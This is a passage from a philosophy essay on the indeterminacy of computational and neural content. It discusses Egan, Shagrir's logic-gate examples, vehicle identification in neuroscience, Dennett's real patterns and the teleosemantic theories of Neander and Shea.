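| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND on the first grouping and OR on the second. In the two descriptions of the two-range gate, the voltages were grouped the same way and only the labels differed. Here the groupings themselves differ, so the vehicles do too. No rule converts one description into the other, because an output of 1 on the second grouping could be medium or high, and so could be 0 or 1 on the first. Whether the gate is faulty can also depend on the description. If it gave a low output for one high and one low input, it would be correct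 as an AND gate (1, 0 → 0) but wrong as an OR gate.

Shagrir thinks the gate's voltages make it implement both AND and OR at once, whether or not they represent anything. In his view, content determines which of the two functions counts as the gate's computation. If low and medium voltages both represent apples and high ones represent oranges, the gate computes AND. If medium voltages represent oranges instead, it computes OR. Only the pattern of same and different contents matters, so replacing apples and oranges with green and red wouldn't change the computation.

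The gate implements both functions, which is an example of plurality. To get indeterminacy, we would have to add that only one of them can be what the gate really computes. Shagrir's argument requires only the weaker claim that a good classification may take account of AND when the gate does one job and OR when it does another. Egan could accept this and say that both facts hold whatever job the gate does, and that the job determines only which one we mention.

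She could also reply, as she did to the first example, that the full table, with all three ranges, fixes what the gate computes. Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo have defended views of this kind, on which a system's full physical or functional profile determines which computation it performs. Shagrir objects that these views make it too hard for different systems to perform the same computation. Suppose one sensor contains an ordinary two-range AND gate and another contains the three-range gate, and both do the same job by computing AND. We would explain them in the same way, but their full tables differ, so on this view they perform different computations. If the three-range gate turned out to respond differently to 1 volt and 2 volts, it would count as performing yet another computation.

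This objection matters more for Egan than for Dewhurst or Coelho Mollo. She wants the same description of a filter to apply to an eye and an ear, and to animals on two planets. She uses familiar functions such as the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which leave out most of what the tissue does. If she identifies the computation with the full table, she loses that generality, but if she keeps the familiar function, she has to explain what selects it.

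Gualtiero Piccinini proposes that the gate's causal connections determine which function it computes. If a high output moves the arm and the other outputs don't, the gate computes AND, whatever its states represent. Shagrir replies by imagining that a medium output moves the arm a little and a high output moves it a lot. The gate then computes OR if any movement counts, and AND if only a large movement does. Counting only movements that reach an apple might not settle the question, because a medium movement might reach the small apples. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, defend a solution that appeals, when necessary, to functions involving the distant environment. Shagrir admits that he hasn't ruled out every such account. If one succeeded, the function computed would not depend on content or on observers. Egan would then have to explain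 why natural functions can determine which computation is performed when she thinks they can't determine the content of a frog's state.

### Adding numbers or presidents

Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that mathematical content is as indeterminate as the cognitive content it was supposed to support. Take a device that adds numbers from 1 to 9, so that its states for 7 and 9 cause its state for 16. Because American presidents are also numbered, we can read the same states as standing for Jackson, the seventh president, Harrison, the ninth, and Lincoln, the sixteenth. On this reading, the device computes a function from pairs of presidents to presidents as reliably as it adds. Facchin sees no principled way to choose between the two readings.

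According to Shagrir, Egan dismisses such readings because they explain nothing. Mathematical content is meant to characterise the causal organisation behind a capacity. But the list of presidents also characterises that organisation, because it has the same structure as the list of numbers. Addition is better mainly because we already know how to add, and because we could also use it to describe a bigger device, for which there haven't been enough presidents. These are good reasons to prefer addition, but they concern its usefulness to us.

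Facchin's other example is a gate that gives a low output for a high input and a high output for a low one. The gate computes negation, which turns true into false and false into true, whether high represents true and low represents false or the reverse. So even when we know that a device negates, we may not know what its high state represents.

A bigger circuit doesn't settle the matter. Facchin connects this gate to the output of another gate, whose output is high only when both its inputs are high. The pair computes "not both" if high is true, and "neither" if high is false. However many gates an engineer adds, the circuit still computes some function when true and false are swapped throughout, though perhaps not an interesting one.

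Facchin also concludes that mathematical contents can't misrepresent, but these examples don't establish that. If the negation gate started giving high for high, it would be wrong on either reading, provided something else determines that its function is negation. The examples do show that the contents of the gate's states depend on a reading, while their causes and effects don't. Orlandi mentions that realists ask why the mathematical description predicts the system's behaviour so well. They answer that the system really does compute with vehicles that have content. For the adder, though, the causal relations among its states are enough to explain why the mathematical description predicts its behaviour, and why a description in terms of presidents would predict it equally well.

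So Egan doesn't need a privileged function if she has a privileged causal table. But such a table already sorts voltages into ranges, and no engineer has specified those ranges for a brain. Kirchhoff holds in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that all discussion of neural computation relies on idealised models. Whether an idealised table still describes something real depends on whether the brain has states that correspond to its rows.

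### Finding the same pattern twice

In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace doubts that neuroscientists have identified such states in the way realists about vehicles require. Scientists usually trust that something is real if they can find it again at another time, in another animal or with another instrument. To find a pattern of neural activity again, a researcher must know which similarities matter.

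A neuron might fire at 10, 20, 30 and 80 milliseconds on one trial, at 15, 45, 65 and 90 on a second, and at 10, 20 and 30 on a third. If the vehicle is the number of spikes, the first two trials contain the same vehicle. If it is the timing of the opening burst, the first and third do. Mace raises similar questions about groups of neurons. Researchers can genetically modify animals so that active neurons glow green, but it isn't obvious whether the vehicle is the arrangement of the glowing cells, the connections among them, or the places they send signals to. Requiring an exact match wouldn't work, because connections differ from brain to brain and change within one brain from moment to moment.

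Neuroscientists deal with this by coarse-graining, or discarding detail until the patterns match. They smooth the record of a neuron's spikes, average the signals from an array of electrodes, or average over a group of animals. We do something similar when we recognise the word "cat" in different typefaces. Mace thinks coarse-graining is sound scientific practice but poor support for realism. It might lump together patterns that the brain treats differently, or remove a detail that the brain relies on. The patterns that suit our instruments may also not be the ones that carry information for the animal.

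Researchers can already cause a behaviour by reactivating a group of cells, which might suggest that we can identify a vehicle by manipulating it and observing the effects. Mace argues that these interventions are still too coarse to show which property of the cells caused the behaviour.

Despite the title of her paper, most of what Mace describes is underdetermination. She says that the criteria for identifying a vehicle are an open empirical question, and that neuroscientists are still working out which characteristics are important. Researchers might be able to answer the question about spikes with a more precise instrument. Suppose that the next cell in the circuit responds identically on the first two trials and differently on the third. Then the number of spikes makes the difference to that cell, however anyone smooths the data. If another cell responds to the timing of the burst, the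 neuron's activity contains two vehicles, one for each cell. Neither discovery requires a label such as "edge". A researcher would still have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as identical, so Mace's problem recurs at the next cell. It is less worrying at the end of the circuit, because a frog either shoots out its tongue or doesn't.

Another objection, from Mace and Roskies, is that researchers need labels to find vehicles. Revising a label can change what researchers take the vehicle to be, for example from a neuron's firing rate to the timing of its spikes. Mace and Roskies concede that a finished theory might describe some piece of neural tissue in purely causal language, but they argue that a philosophy of neuroscience built on that final result would ignore most of what neuroscientists do.

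Egan answers that a label can help researchers discover a vehicle without being essential to it. She also points out that theorists want their theories to hold in surroundings where the original label would make no sense. This seems right. A doctor may find a kidney stone only because the patient complained of pain, but can then describe its size and composition without mentioning the pain. But Egan's answer works only if researchers can likewise specify the vehicle without the label once they have found it. In some of the best-known work on populations of neurons, researchers use the task variables themselves to define the relevant patterns.

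### Four axes in the prefrontal cortex

Burnston examines an experiment that Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues published in 2013. Monkeys watched a field of moving coloured dots. The experimenters separately varied how many dots moved together to the left or right and the proportions of two colours, such as red and green. On each trial a cue told the monkey whether to judge motion or colour, and the monkey answered by looking left or right. The correct answer for the same dots could therefore differ between trials. If most of the dots were red and moving right, the monkey might have to look right on a motion trial and left on a colour trial.

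Most of the cells recorded in the prefrontal cortex had mixed selectivity, so the experimenters couldn't point to one group of cells for motion and another for colour. They looked for patterns across the whole population instead. An invented pair of neurons shows how this can work:

| Dots | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, red | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
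| right, green | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 |
| left, red | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| left, green | 10 | 20 | 30 | −10 |

Both neurons respond to both motion and colour, but the sum of their firing rates depends only on motion and the difference only on colour. If we plot the two rates against each other, the sum and the difference are two directions, or axes, on the graph.

Mante and colleagues did this with many more cells and four variables: motion, colour, context (which task the cue called for) and choice. They first used principal components analysis to reduce the population's activity to 12 components, which captured most of its variation. They then found the combination of these components that best followed each variable. Finally, they adjusted the four resulting axes to be at right angles, so the right angles come from the method rather than from the brain.

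When they followed the population's activity along these axes, they found that both motion and colour affected it in both tasks, but only motion pushed it towards a choice on motion trials, and only colour did on colour trials. To see how a brain might do this, they trained an artificial network in which every unit received every kind of input, and then gave it brief pulses of motion or colour. On motion trials, a pulse of colour disturbed the network's activity, but the activity soon returned to where it had been, while a pulse of motion left it closer to a choice. The effects were reversed on colour trials.

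### How many vehicles?

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, who thinks a state's content depends partly on what the system has the function of achieving, discusses the experiment in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Burnston reports that Shea finds one vehicle for the context and another for the input. The input vehicle varies in one way with motion and in another with colour, and the system turns it into a single quantity that drives the choice.

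Burnston thinks this division is arbitrary. The input could just as well be two vehicles, one for motion and one for colour, or the input and the context could be a single vehicle that varies in three ways. Nearly every cell contributes to everything, so there are no separate parts to count. The population also always has some position on all four axes, so it never represents the input first and the choice afterwards.

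Shea considers lumping context and input together, but says this "would be less explanatory" because it would hide how the system performs the task. Burnston replies that this shows only which division helps us understand the system. Shea could also treat the whole population as one step in a longer process, with separate vehicles in other brain regions. Burnston doubts this would help, since cells with mixed selectivity are common in those regions too.

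Burnston still thinks there are real vehicles here. He holds that a system has distinct vehicles for several variables if each variable has a distinct effect on how the system's activity develops, and these effects enable the system to fulfil a task function. A task function, in Shea's sense, is an outcome that a system produces robustly because natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised it. The vehicles can overlap completely in space, as those for the sum and the difference do in the two invented neurons.

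The number of vehicles matters less to what a state represents than this dispute suggests. The population misrepresents motion in the same cases whether motion and colour share one vehicle or have two. The dispute matters more for Egan, because she is a realist about the structures a computation uses and the order in which it uses them. Burnston allows that several algorithms might describe the same population equally well, with no fact about which is correct. If so, he can keep his account of vehicles, but Egan must give up a second component of her theory proper.

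### What the experimenters supplied

The experimenters chose the four variables, and a regression will fit an axis to almost any variable related to the activity. In the invented example, right and red can count as +1, and left and green as −1. A colleague might then replace motion and colour with u = (motion + colour)/2 and v = (motion − colour)/2. The first neuron fires at 20 + 10u and the second at 20 + 10v. So each neuron is pure, and u and v have distinct effects on the system because they affect different cells. Those effects also enable the animal to succeed, since u + v gives the motion and u − v gives the colour. The colleague's variables seem to meet Burnston's criterion as well as the original ones do.

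The task provides a reason to prefer motion and colour to u and v. The right answer depends only on motion in motion trials and only on colour in colour trials, while neither u nor v determines the answer when its value is 0. The experimenters invented the task too, but they used motion and colour both to train the monkeys and to analyse the data. The analysis only described the result, whereas the training changed the monkeys' brains, and that change would have lasted even if everyone had forgotten why it was made. Similarly, an engineer decides what a dial in a car will show, but once the dial is installed, its connection to the fuel tank doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it.

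So some facts hold whichever axes a researcher draws. On motion trials, changing the colours while the motion stays the same makes little difference to the monkey's choice. The colleague can also state this fact in terms of u and v, although it takes longer, and no choice of axes makes it false. This is enough for Burnston's limited realism about patterns that matter to the task, but it doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex has exactly four vehicles, since untested variables, such as how much reward the monkey expected, might also have had distinct effects.

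The surviving facts also concern a trained monkey. Without the training, the firing rates would give no reason to prefer motion and colour to u and v. Egan could count the training among the causes that explain the monkey's behaviour, but she would then have to rely on history to identify a vehicle, and realists such as Shea rely on the same history to identify its content.

### Pragmatism about vehicles and content

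Mace and Roskies expect Egan's combination of realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content to collapse into either realism about both or pragmatism about both. They name Rosa Cao and Mazviita Chirimuuta as pragmatists about both. On that view, a researcher's purposes help determine where one neural state ends and another begins, as well as what each represents. Egan denies that her position is unstable, since she argues for each half separately.

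Pragmatism about vehicles still allows for facts about whether a pattern of neural activity recurs, relative to a chosen way of dividing up that activity. Someone who counts spikes in 100-millisecond stretches has chosen the length of the stretch, but that choice doesn't determine whether the same count recurs tomorrow. Burnston describes Chirimuuta's view of computational posits as a "perspectival" realism, which suggests that she doesn't regard them as mere inventions.

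Chirimuuta's comments on Egan's book are more about content than vehicles. She accepts that scientists can interpret their models as representing things without committing themselves to the existence of representations. But she follows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in separating the space of causes, where scientific explanations belong, from the space of reasons, where people justify what they think and do. The everyday notion of representation belongs to the space of reasons, and she thinks it needs no support from neuroscience.

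This would help a pragmatist stop the regress that begins if the content of a researcher's purpose is itself relative to a further purpose. Chirimuuta can say that the purpose has its own content because the researcher can give reasons for it. Egan can't say this as easily, since she treats the content of ordinary beliefs as a gloss too.

In *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan doubts that the two spaces are so cleanly separate. When we say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it was raining, we give a cause of her behaviour and also judge it reasonable. If Egan is right, Chirimuuta still has to explain how a belief can have definite content as a reason when the brain state that moves the person's arm has definite content only relative to someone's purpose.

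## Dennett's real patterns and rival interpretations

Egan lets a theorist's purposes decide what a state represents. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) gave purposes a smaller role. He thought that people choose which patterns to follow, but that the patterns exist whether or not anyone follows them. He developed this view for beliefs, which he wanted to call real without having to find each one in the brain.

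### Bars in a grid of dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) starts with six grids of 900 dots. One program made them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which gives five black bars. It also added random noise, more to some grids than to others. In one grid the bars are almost perfect, and another has so much noise that nobody could tell there had ever been bars.

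Someone can send a grid of dots by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by giving the rule for the bars and identifying the dots that break it. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

If a fraction p of the dots break the rule, and they are scattered at random, the most efficient way of saying which ones they are takes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per dot. With a rule that takes 20 bits to state, the costs are:

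| Dots that break the rule | Bits per dot for exceptions | Exceptions in 900 dots | Total with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 73 | 93 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 422 | 442 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 730 | 750 |
| 50% | 1 | 900 | 920 |

The rule still saves 150 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half are wrong, it saves nothing, and Dennett denies that the grid still contains the bars, even though the same program produced it. An inefficient code can miss a possible saving. For example, identifying each exception by its position takes about 9.8 bits, so 90 exceptions would take 883 bits and the whole description would take 903, more than the 900 needed to record every dot directly. Dennett therefore requires only that a shorter description exist.

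On Dennett's view, a pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, but noticing it depends a lot on the observer. If someone converted a noisy grid into a string of letters and digits, few people would suspect that the string contained a pattern. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss.

### From dots to beliefs

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and all update together in steps. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. This rule determines everything that happens, but we can predict some of it without working out every cell. A group of five cells called a glider reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, so we can predict where it will be. The prediction is slightly risky because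 stray cells may get in the way.

A big enough grid in Conway's Game of Life could contain a computer that plays chess. Predicting its next move cell by cell would mean tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who realised that it was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one. Dennett thinks that we gain as much when we explain people by their beliefs and desires. We can easily predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at them, but we could not hope to calculate this from the light entering their eyes and the chemistry of their nerves.

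Jerry Fodor held that such a pattern is real only if it also exists, with less noise, among structures in the brain. Dennett answers with another set of grids, which began with black dots clustered loosely around five positions. A program then picked narrow windows at random and made all the dots in each window match the majority. Repeating this produced fairly sharp bars, though none of the program's steps specified bars. Beliefs could similarly be clear in people's behavior without a separate brain structure for each one.

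### Two rules that tie

Several patterns can be real in the same data. Suppose one rule takes 100 bits to state and is wrong about 10 per cent of the dots, and another takes 20 bits and is wrong about 13 per cent:

100 + 900 × 0.469 ≈ 522

20 + 900 × 0.557 ≈ 522

Each rule saves about 378 bits. The first rule is wrong about 90 dots and the second about 117. If both are wrong about the same 30 dots, the rules give different colours for 147 dots. Two people who use different rules can agree on the colour of every dot in the grid, but they will still disagree about which dots are noise.

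Dennett imagines two men, Brown and Jones, who each have a system for working out the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella, and who use it to bet on what she will do. The systems agree about most things, and both men do well. When they bet differently, sometimes one wins and sometimes the other, and neither can find anything in his losses that would improve his system. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can attribute his failure to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one system the true account of what Ella believed.

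Evidence from the last seconds of Ella's life would presumably favour Brown. Dennett grants this but replies that such evidence comes from a more detailed kind of description than either man was using, and that similar warning signs would have come before Brown's own mistakes. He also thinks some systems of interpretation are bad, such as one that an interpreter can save only by adding ever stranger beliefs (for example, that the bullets were chocolates in foil).

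Dennett offers the example as a correction to Davidson, who compared rival interpretations to Celsius and Fahrenheit. Rival interpretations can lead people to make different bets, but the choice of temperature scale never changes how anyone bets on the weather. Rawling concluded from a similar flaw in the comparison that there would be no beliefs left to measure, while Dennett concludes that there can be two real patterns.

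The dot example suggests that such ties are harder to sustain than Dennett implies. A description includes its rule only once, but its list of exceptions grows as dots are added. If there were 1,800 dots and each rule kept its error rate, describing them would take about 944 bits with the first rule and about 1,023 with the second. A tie lasts only if the two rules are wrong about equally often.

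A description that used both rules could also be shorter than one that used either rule alone. Where the rules agree, they correctly predict 723 of 753 dots, so the description could treat those 753 as nearly certain and the other 147 as doubtful. It would take about 445 bits, including the 120 needed to state both rules. An interpreter who combined Brown's system with Jones's might likewise make better bets than either of them. But this would not show which of them was right about Ella, because the combined system gives little guidance on the cases where they differ.

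A footnote in *Real Patterns* describes two people who predict exactly the same behaviour from an artefact but interpret it as two different Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. On both interpretations the artefact occasionally makes errors, but the two people disagree about which events are the errors. Dennett says the question of which machine it really is "has no answer". This case is closer to the dispute over the frog, where everyone can agree about when the frog snaps.

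### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, had already described an American drinks machine that goes into a state, which he calls Q, when someone puts in a quarter. Certain worthless metal discs, or slugs, also put it into Q. Going into Q in response to a slug counts as a mistake only because the people who built and own the machine want it to detect quarters.

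Someone then takes the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 came from the same metal stock as American quarters, and standard machines couldn't tell the two apart. Nothing inside the machine has changed. But if the owner of the local drinks franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, Q now means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and an American quarter counts as a slug. If the machine reached Panama by accident, Dennett thinks its first response to a quarter-balboa means nothing, and its later responses acquire their new meaning once people start to rely on it.

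Many philosophers would accept this about a drinks machine, since its content comes from its users. Dennett says the same of people, with natural selection in place of the franchise owner. When more than one account of what selection favoured is well supported, he thinks there is no fact about which is right. Bennett objects that Dennett gives no reason why deriving from natural selection should make content indeterminate. He also thinks evolution is the wrong place to look, because people had good grounds for attributing beliefs to each other long before anyone had heard of it.

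Dennett has to appeal to what people use the machine for when he says that it is wrong about slugs, because counting bits would not give that verdict. Suppose that people put in 900 quarters, 50 slugs that it accepts and 50 other objects that it rejects. "It accepts quarters" doesn't specify which of the other 100 objects it accepted, and adding that takes 100 bits. "It accepts quarters and slugs of this kind" has no exceptions, so it is the better description if we can specify the slugs in fewer than 100 bits. On that description the machine never makes a mistake, so an exception to a pattern is not the same as an error.

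### Labels as patterns

If Dennett is right about patterns, a researcher who chooses a list of variables is choosing which pattern in a neuron's activity to track. According to Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, the observer does not determine how well a description compresses the data, but which of several good descriptions they should use depends on their goals, how much error they can tolerate and how much calculation they can manage.

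Even a weak label may describe a real pattern. Zhang and Zador's ten variables explained on average 9 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity while the rats watched the dots. If the variation follows a bell curve, knowing the variables shortens a description of the activity by about 0.07 bits per trial. A label that took 20 bits to state would save that many bits after roughly 300 trials.

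On Dennett's view, a state's content is indeterminate only if rival interpretations do about equally well and disagree about when the state is in error. Most disagreements about labels don't meet this condition. The researcher who described the first invented neuron by the two options' values and the colleague who described it by their average were describing the same pattern. Other labels describe different patterns, one of which leaves more exceptions. Both patterns can be real, just as a coarse map and a fine map can both be accurate, but there is still a fact about how well each label does.

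For Dennett, labels are more than a gloss in Egan's sense, because a theory without content would miss real regularities. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant window. The same sign would draw a smaller crowd in Tokyo, and its meaning to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. He concludes that its meaning makes a causal difference. Egan could answer that each passer-by's brain states explain their behaviour without any mention of lunch. Dennett could accept this, but explaining the crowd state by state would be like describing a pattern by listing every dot.

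A gloss can also be a good label because it suits someone's purpose, even if it improves no prediction, whereas on Dennett's account a label describes a pattern only if it shortens the description of the data. In *Neural Representations Observed* (2018), Piccinini and a co-author nevertheless class Dennett's earlier work as antirealist about content, because it makes content a matter of interpretation. Dennett declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism.

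### How much depends on the language?

The length of a description depends on the language used. For any grid, however random, we could invent a language with a one-symbol name for it. Dennett considers a simple version of this trick, which names his six grids A to F, and answers that a system of description must be able to describe every possible grid. Naming them all would take names of 900 bits. But a language could describe every grid and still reserve a very short name for one of them.

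The mathematics of compression gives a better answer. The lengths of descriptions in any two general-purpose languages differ by no more than the length of a program that translates between the languages. Because that program's length is fixed, the difference matters less as the data grow. The translation for a change of variables is usually short. Two brief equations turn the options' values into their average and half their difference, so this change can hardly affect the length of a label's description, and it leaves the exceptions as they were.

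The choice of language matters most when rivals are close. In a language where both rules for the dots took 60 bits to state, describing the dots would take 482 bits in total with the first rule and 562 with the second, so the rules would not tie. With much more data, the first rule would give the shorter description in either language. But if two rules are wrong equally often, the better one is the one that is shorter to state, and which one that is can depend on the language. The objection therefore does little to undermine the claim that there are patterns, and it lends some support to Dennett's claim that nothing need settle which of two close rivals is correct.

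### Is every pattern real?

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that Dennett can't separate real patterns from bogus ones. Oceanographers find several patterns in one set of measurements of sea height. They attribute a bulge around the equator to the earth's rotation, and broad hills and valleys to variations in gravity. Tides and currents produce smaller patterns. Someone who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise. Mathematically, we can split any data into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways.

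McAllister then imagines data containing two patterns, one caused by some structure in the world and one caused by nothing, where the first compresses the data better. An experimenter could change the other causes at work so that noise buried the first pattern and the second compressed the data better. The first pattern would still have the same cause, but it would no longer count as real by the compression test. McAllister also rejects prediction as a test. Any pattern will turn up in new data with some amount of noise, and he thinks any limit on that amount would be arbitrary. Since something in the world causes every part of the data, he concludes that all patterns are real.

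James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to make the test for real patterns stricter by ruling out a pattern if a more economical one supports the same predictions. McAllister replies that this would leave at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one cause.

Dennett never answered McAllister. Tyler Millhouse, who co-edited the book containing McAllister's chapter, says in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that Dennett had planned to reply to each chapter but died first. Dennett could probably have accepted the point about noise, since he had already denied that his noisiest grid contained any bars. He was asking which patterns are in the data, while McAllister asks which ones are evidence of causes behind the data. Most of McAllister's patterns also save no bits. A rule for the dots made up by tossing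 a coin 900 times would get about half of them wrong and take more bits than the full list.

McAllister's argument is a stronger objection to inferring what a neuron represents from how well a label compresses its recordings. The degree of compression depends partly on whatever else was affecting the neuron during the recording.

### Counting the cost of interpretation

Millhouse worries instead that researchers often interpret their measurements heavily before they look for a pattern. His example, according to an account by the Santa Fe Institute, is a brain scan of a dead salmon that showed a signal correlated with taking another's perspective. The researchers published it to warn others against reading too much into such scans. In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Millhouse proposes that a pattern is less real the more complicated the interpretation it requires. He measures an interpretation's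 complexity by the length of the program needed to turn the system's physical states into the states that the pattern is about.

Dennett's account of real patterns would help with the device that adds numbers or, on another reading, combines American presidents. A short rule, such as rounding each voltage to the nearest whole number, turns the device's states into numbers. The other reading needs the same rule plus a list of presidents. Addition is then the more real pattern, and not just the one we find more useful, although a language with the list built in would reduce the difference in length between the two rules.

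The proposal doesn't help choose between interpretations that are about equally simple. Reading a high voltage as 1 is no more complicated than reading it as 0, so the same gate could still count as an OR gate or an AND gate. Reading the frog's state as "fly" takes about as much work as reading it as "food".

### From whole agents to single neurons

Brown and Jones have a lifetime of Ella's behaviour to interpret. A neuron's behaviour gives an interpreter much less evidence, so the claim that its content is also a matter of real patterns needs further argument.

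Dennett takes such a step himself. If the signal from a frog's eye means "fly", he says, then the eye misinforms the brain when the frog sees a pellet. If it means "dark patch", the signal is correct and the mistake comes later. He also discusses Valentino Braitenberg's suggestion about circuits, found in fish and people alike, that respond to shapes with a vertical axis of symmetry. Before there were buildings, almost the only things that looked like that were other animals facing the viewer. Dennett proposes that the signal means roughly "someone is looking at you", so a harmless symmetrical object sets off a false alarm. He bases this on the benefit that explains why animals have the circuit, not on compression. He adds that there is no principled way to make the content more exact than the circuit's function makes it, for instance by choosing between "predator" and "predator, mate or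 rival".

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies compression to the inside of a network, aiming to choose the features that describe its activity in the fewest bits. In the paper's simplest example, two features, A and B, sometimes occur together. We can describe the activity with those two features or with three: A alone, B alone, and both. Suppose that A and B each occur in 10 per cent of cases and that we encode each feature separately. The two-feature description then takes 0.94 bits per case. The three-feature description takes 0.95 bits if A and B coincide in 1 per cent of cases, as they would by chance, and 0.86 if they coincide in 5 per cent. At about 2.5 per cent, the two descriptions are equally short. So descriptions that differ over how many features a network has can compress its activity about equally well. But Ayonrinde and colleagues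 don't guarantee that the features found are the true factors behind the data, and choosing a set of features doesn't determine when any of them is in error.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply Dennett's idea of real patterns to language. They think linguists have found many of the real patterns of language, and that researchers need linguists' concepts to understand how a brain or a language model handles it. They rely partly on experiments in which researchers change a model's internal states and observe the effect on its output. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because they show that the pattern affects what the model does.

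On Gładziejewski's account, the brain itself looks for patterns. He argues that people learn about the world by building internal models that compress sensory input. If so, a researcher's list of variables could simply be wrong about a brain, because it tracks a real pattern that the brain's own models leave out.

Bennett thinks talk of beliefs and wants is justified only when it unites behaviour that has nothing simpler in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, that description covers the facts, and we don't need to add that the animal wants food. We need to mention food when the animal gets it in many different ways, in response to many different signs. Bennett was writing about whole animals. If his condition applies to their parts too, many neurons would fail it. Dennett's symmetry circuit would also fail, because "symmetrical about a vertical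 axis" already covers everything that sets the circuit off.

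## What in the system could fix its content

A description of what sets off Dennett's symmetry circuit leaves out why animals have the circuit and what the rest of the brain does with its signal. Realists about content think that facts like these can make one label right and another wrong. If they are right, the argument for indeterminacy has a false second premise, namely that nothing in the system or its surroundings makes one choice of variables correct.

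### Two theories and one toad

Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea both explain content by functions that depend on a system's history. Neander bases content on what a state has the function of responding to, while Shea bases it on what the state helps the animal achieve.

On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents C if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to C. She applies this to toads, which snap at prey and at many things that look like prey, and concludes that the toad's perceptual state represents "something small, dark and moving". *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her 2017 book, gives the two principles behind this conclusion. A perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and the brain must be able to extract visual content from what reaches the retina. The content "food" fails both tests, because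 a worm's nutritional value makes no difference to the light it reflects. The toad is also sensitive to the image on its retina, so Neander adds that when a system responds to a distant thing by responding to a nearer one, the state represents the distant thing.

Shea combines task functions, which are stabilised outcomes such as a rat reaching food, with relations to the world that a system can exploit. The simplest exploitable relation is a correlation. A state R carries information about a condition C if C is more probable when R occurs, that is, if P(C | R) > P(C). Another exploitable relation is a match in structure, as when the links between a rat's place cells correspond to the distances between places.

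Correlations are so common that they can't fix content alone. Shea, replying to reviewers of his *Representation in Cognitive Science*, imagines a place cell that fires when a rat is at location L, where there is also a little black dot on the floor. Suppose the cell's firing raises the probability that the rat is at L from 0.05 to 0.9. It then raises the probability that the rat is near a dot by just as much. On Shea's theory, the cell represents only the condition that helped to stabilise the behaviour. In the past, the rat set off from L in a certain direction, found food and learned to do the same again. The cell represents the location because the route worked as a result of the rat being at L, and the dot played no part in that.

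Many states play no such direct part. In another of Shea's examples, an animal learns to reach for a moving object. Some of its states correlate with the colours of surfaces and others with motion at particular points, and its brain combines them to work out which way the whole object is moving. Only the object's direction explains why the reach succeeded. The earlier states represent colour and local motion because together those conditions make a certain direction more likely, and the brain combines the states in a way that reflects this relation.

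Shea applies the theory to the frog. Its ancestors survived because there was a fly where they aimed their tongues, and the fly's black colour did not nourish them. Similarly, bigger objects are often heavier, but a pair of scales tips because of their mass, not their volume. The same reasoning would give the toad's state the content "prey", whereas Neander gives it "something small, dark and moving".

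Suppose a toad snaps 100 times: 85 times at prey, 10 times at strips of dark card and, after a brain injury, 5 times at the experimenter's hand. On Neander's theory, only the 5 snaps at the hand are errors. These are exactly the times the toad's visual system failed to do its job, so the errors explain failures of vision. On Shea's theory, the 10 snaps at card are errors too. The 15 errors are then exactly the times the toad got no meal, and they explain its failures to feed.

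Egan could say that the choice between the theories therefore depends on which failures interest us. But the disagreement doesn't prove that no fact settles the matter. Neither theory refers to a researcher's list of variables, each implies a definite answer about the card, and one of them may be wrong about what representation is. Or both may be partly right. Natural selection favoured toads whose state varied with small dark moving things, and it favoured them because the state varied with prey. If a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, and not just what it has the function of responding to, then the toad's state has both contents, which would be a case of plurality.

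Some of the disagreement may be empirical. Shea remarks that animals usually use an early visual signal for several purposes, which favours contents like "little black thing". If the toad also used its signal to steer around small obstacles, "prey" would explain only some of the toad's successes, and Shea's theory would give an answer closer to Neander's. So how toads use the signal is relevant even to someone who thinks its content is indeterminate.

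Both theories face Searle's objection that calling something a function adds a value of our own. In a second reply about *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea denies that success in his sense is good or bad. Accurate representations can help someone catch a falling child or stab a person in the heart. An outcome counts as a success because it is a task function, whatever anyone thinks of it.

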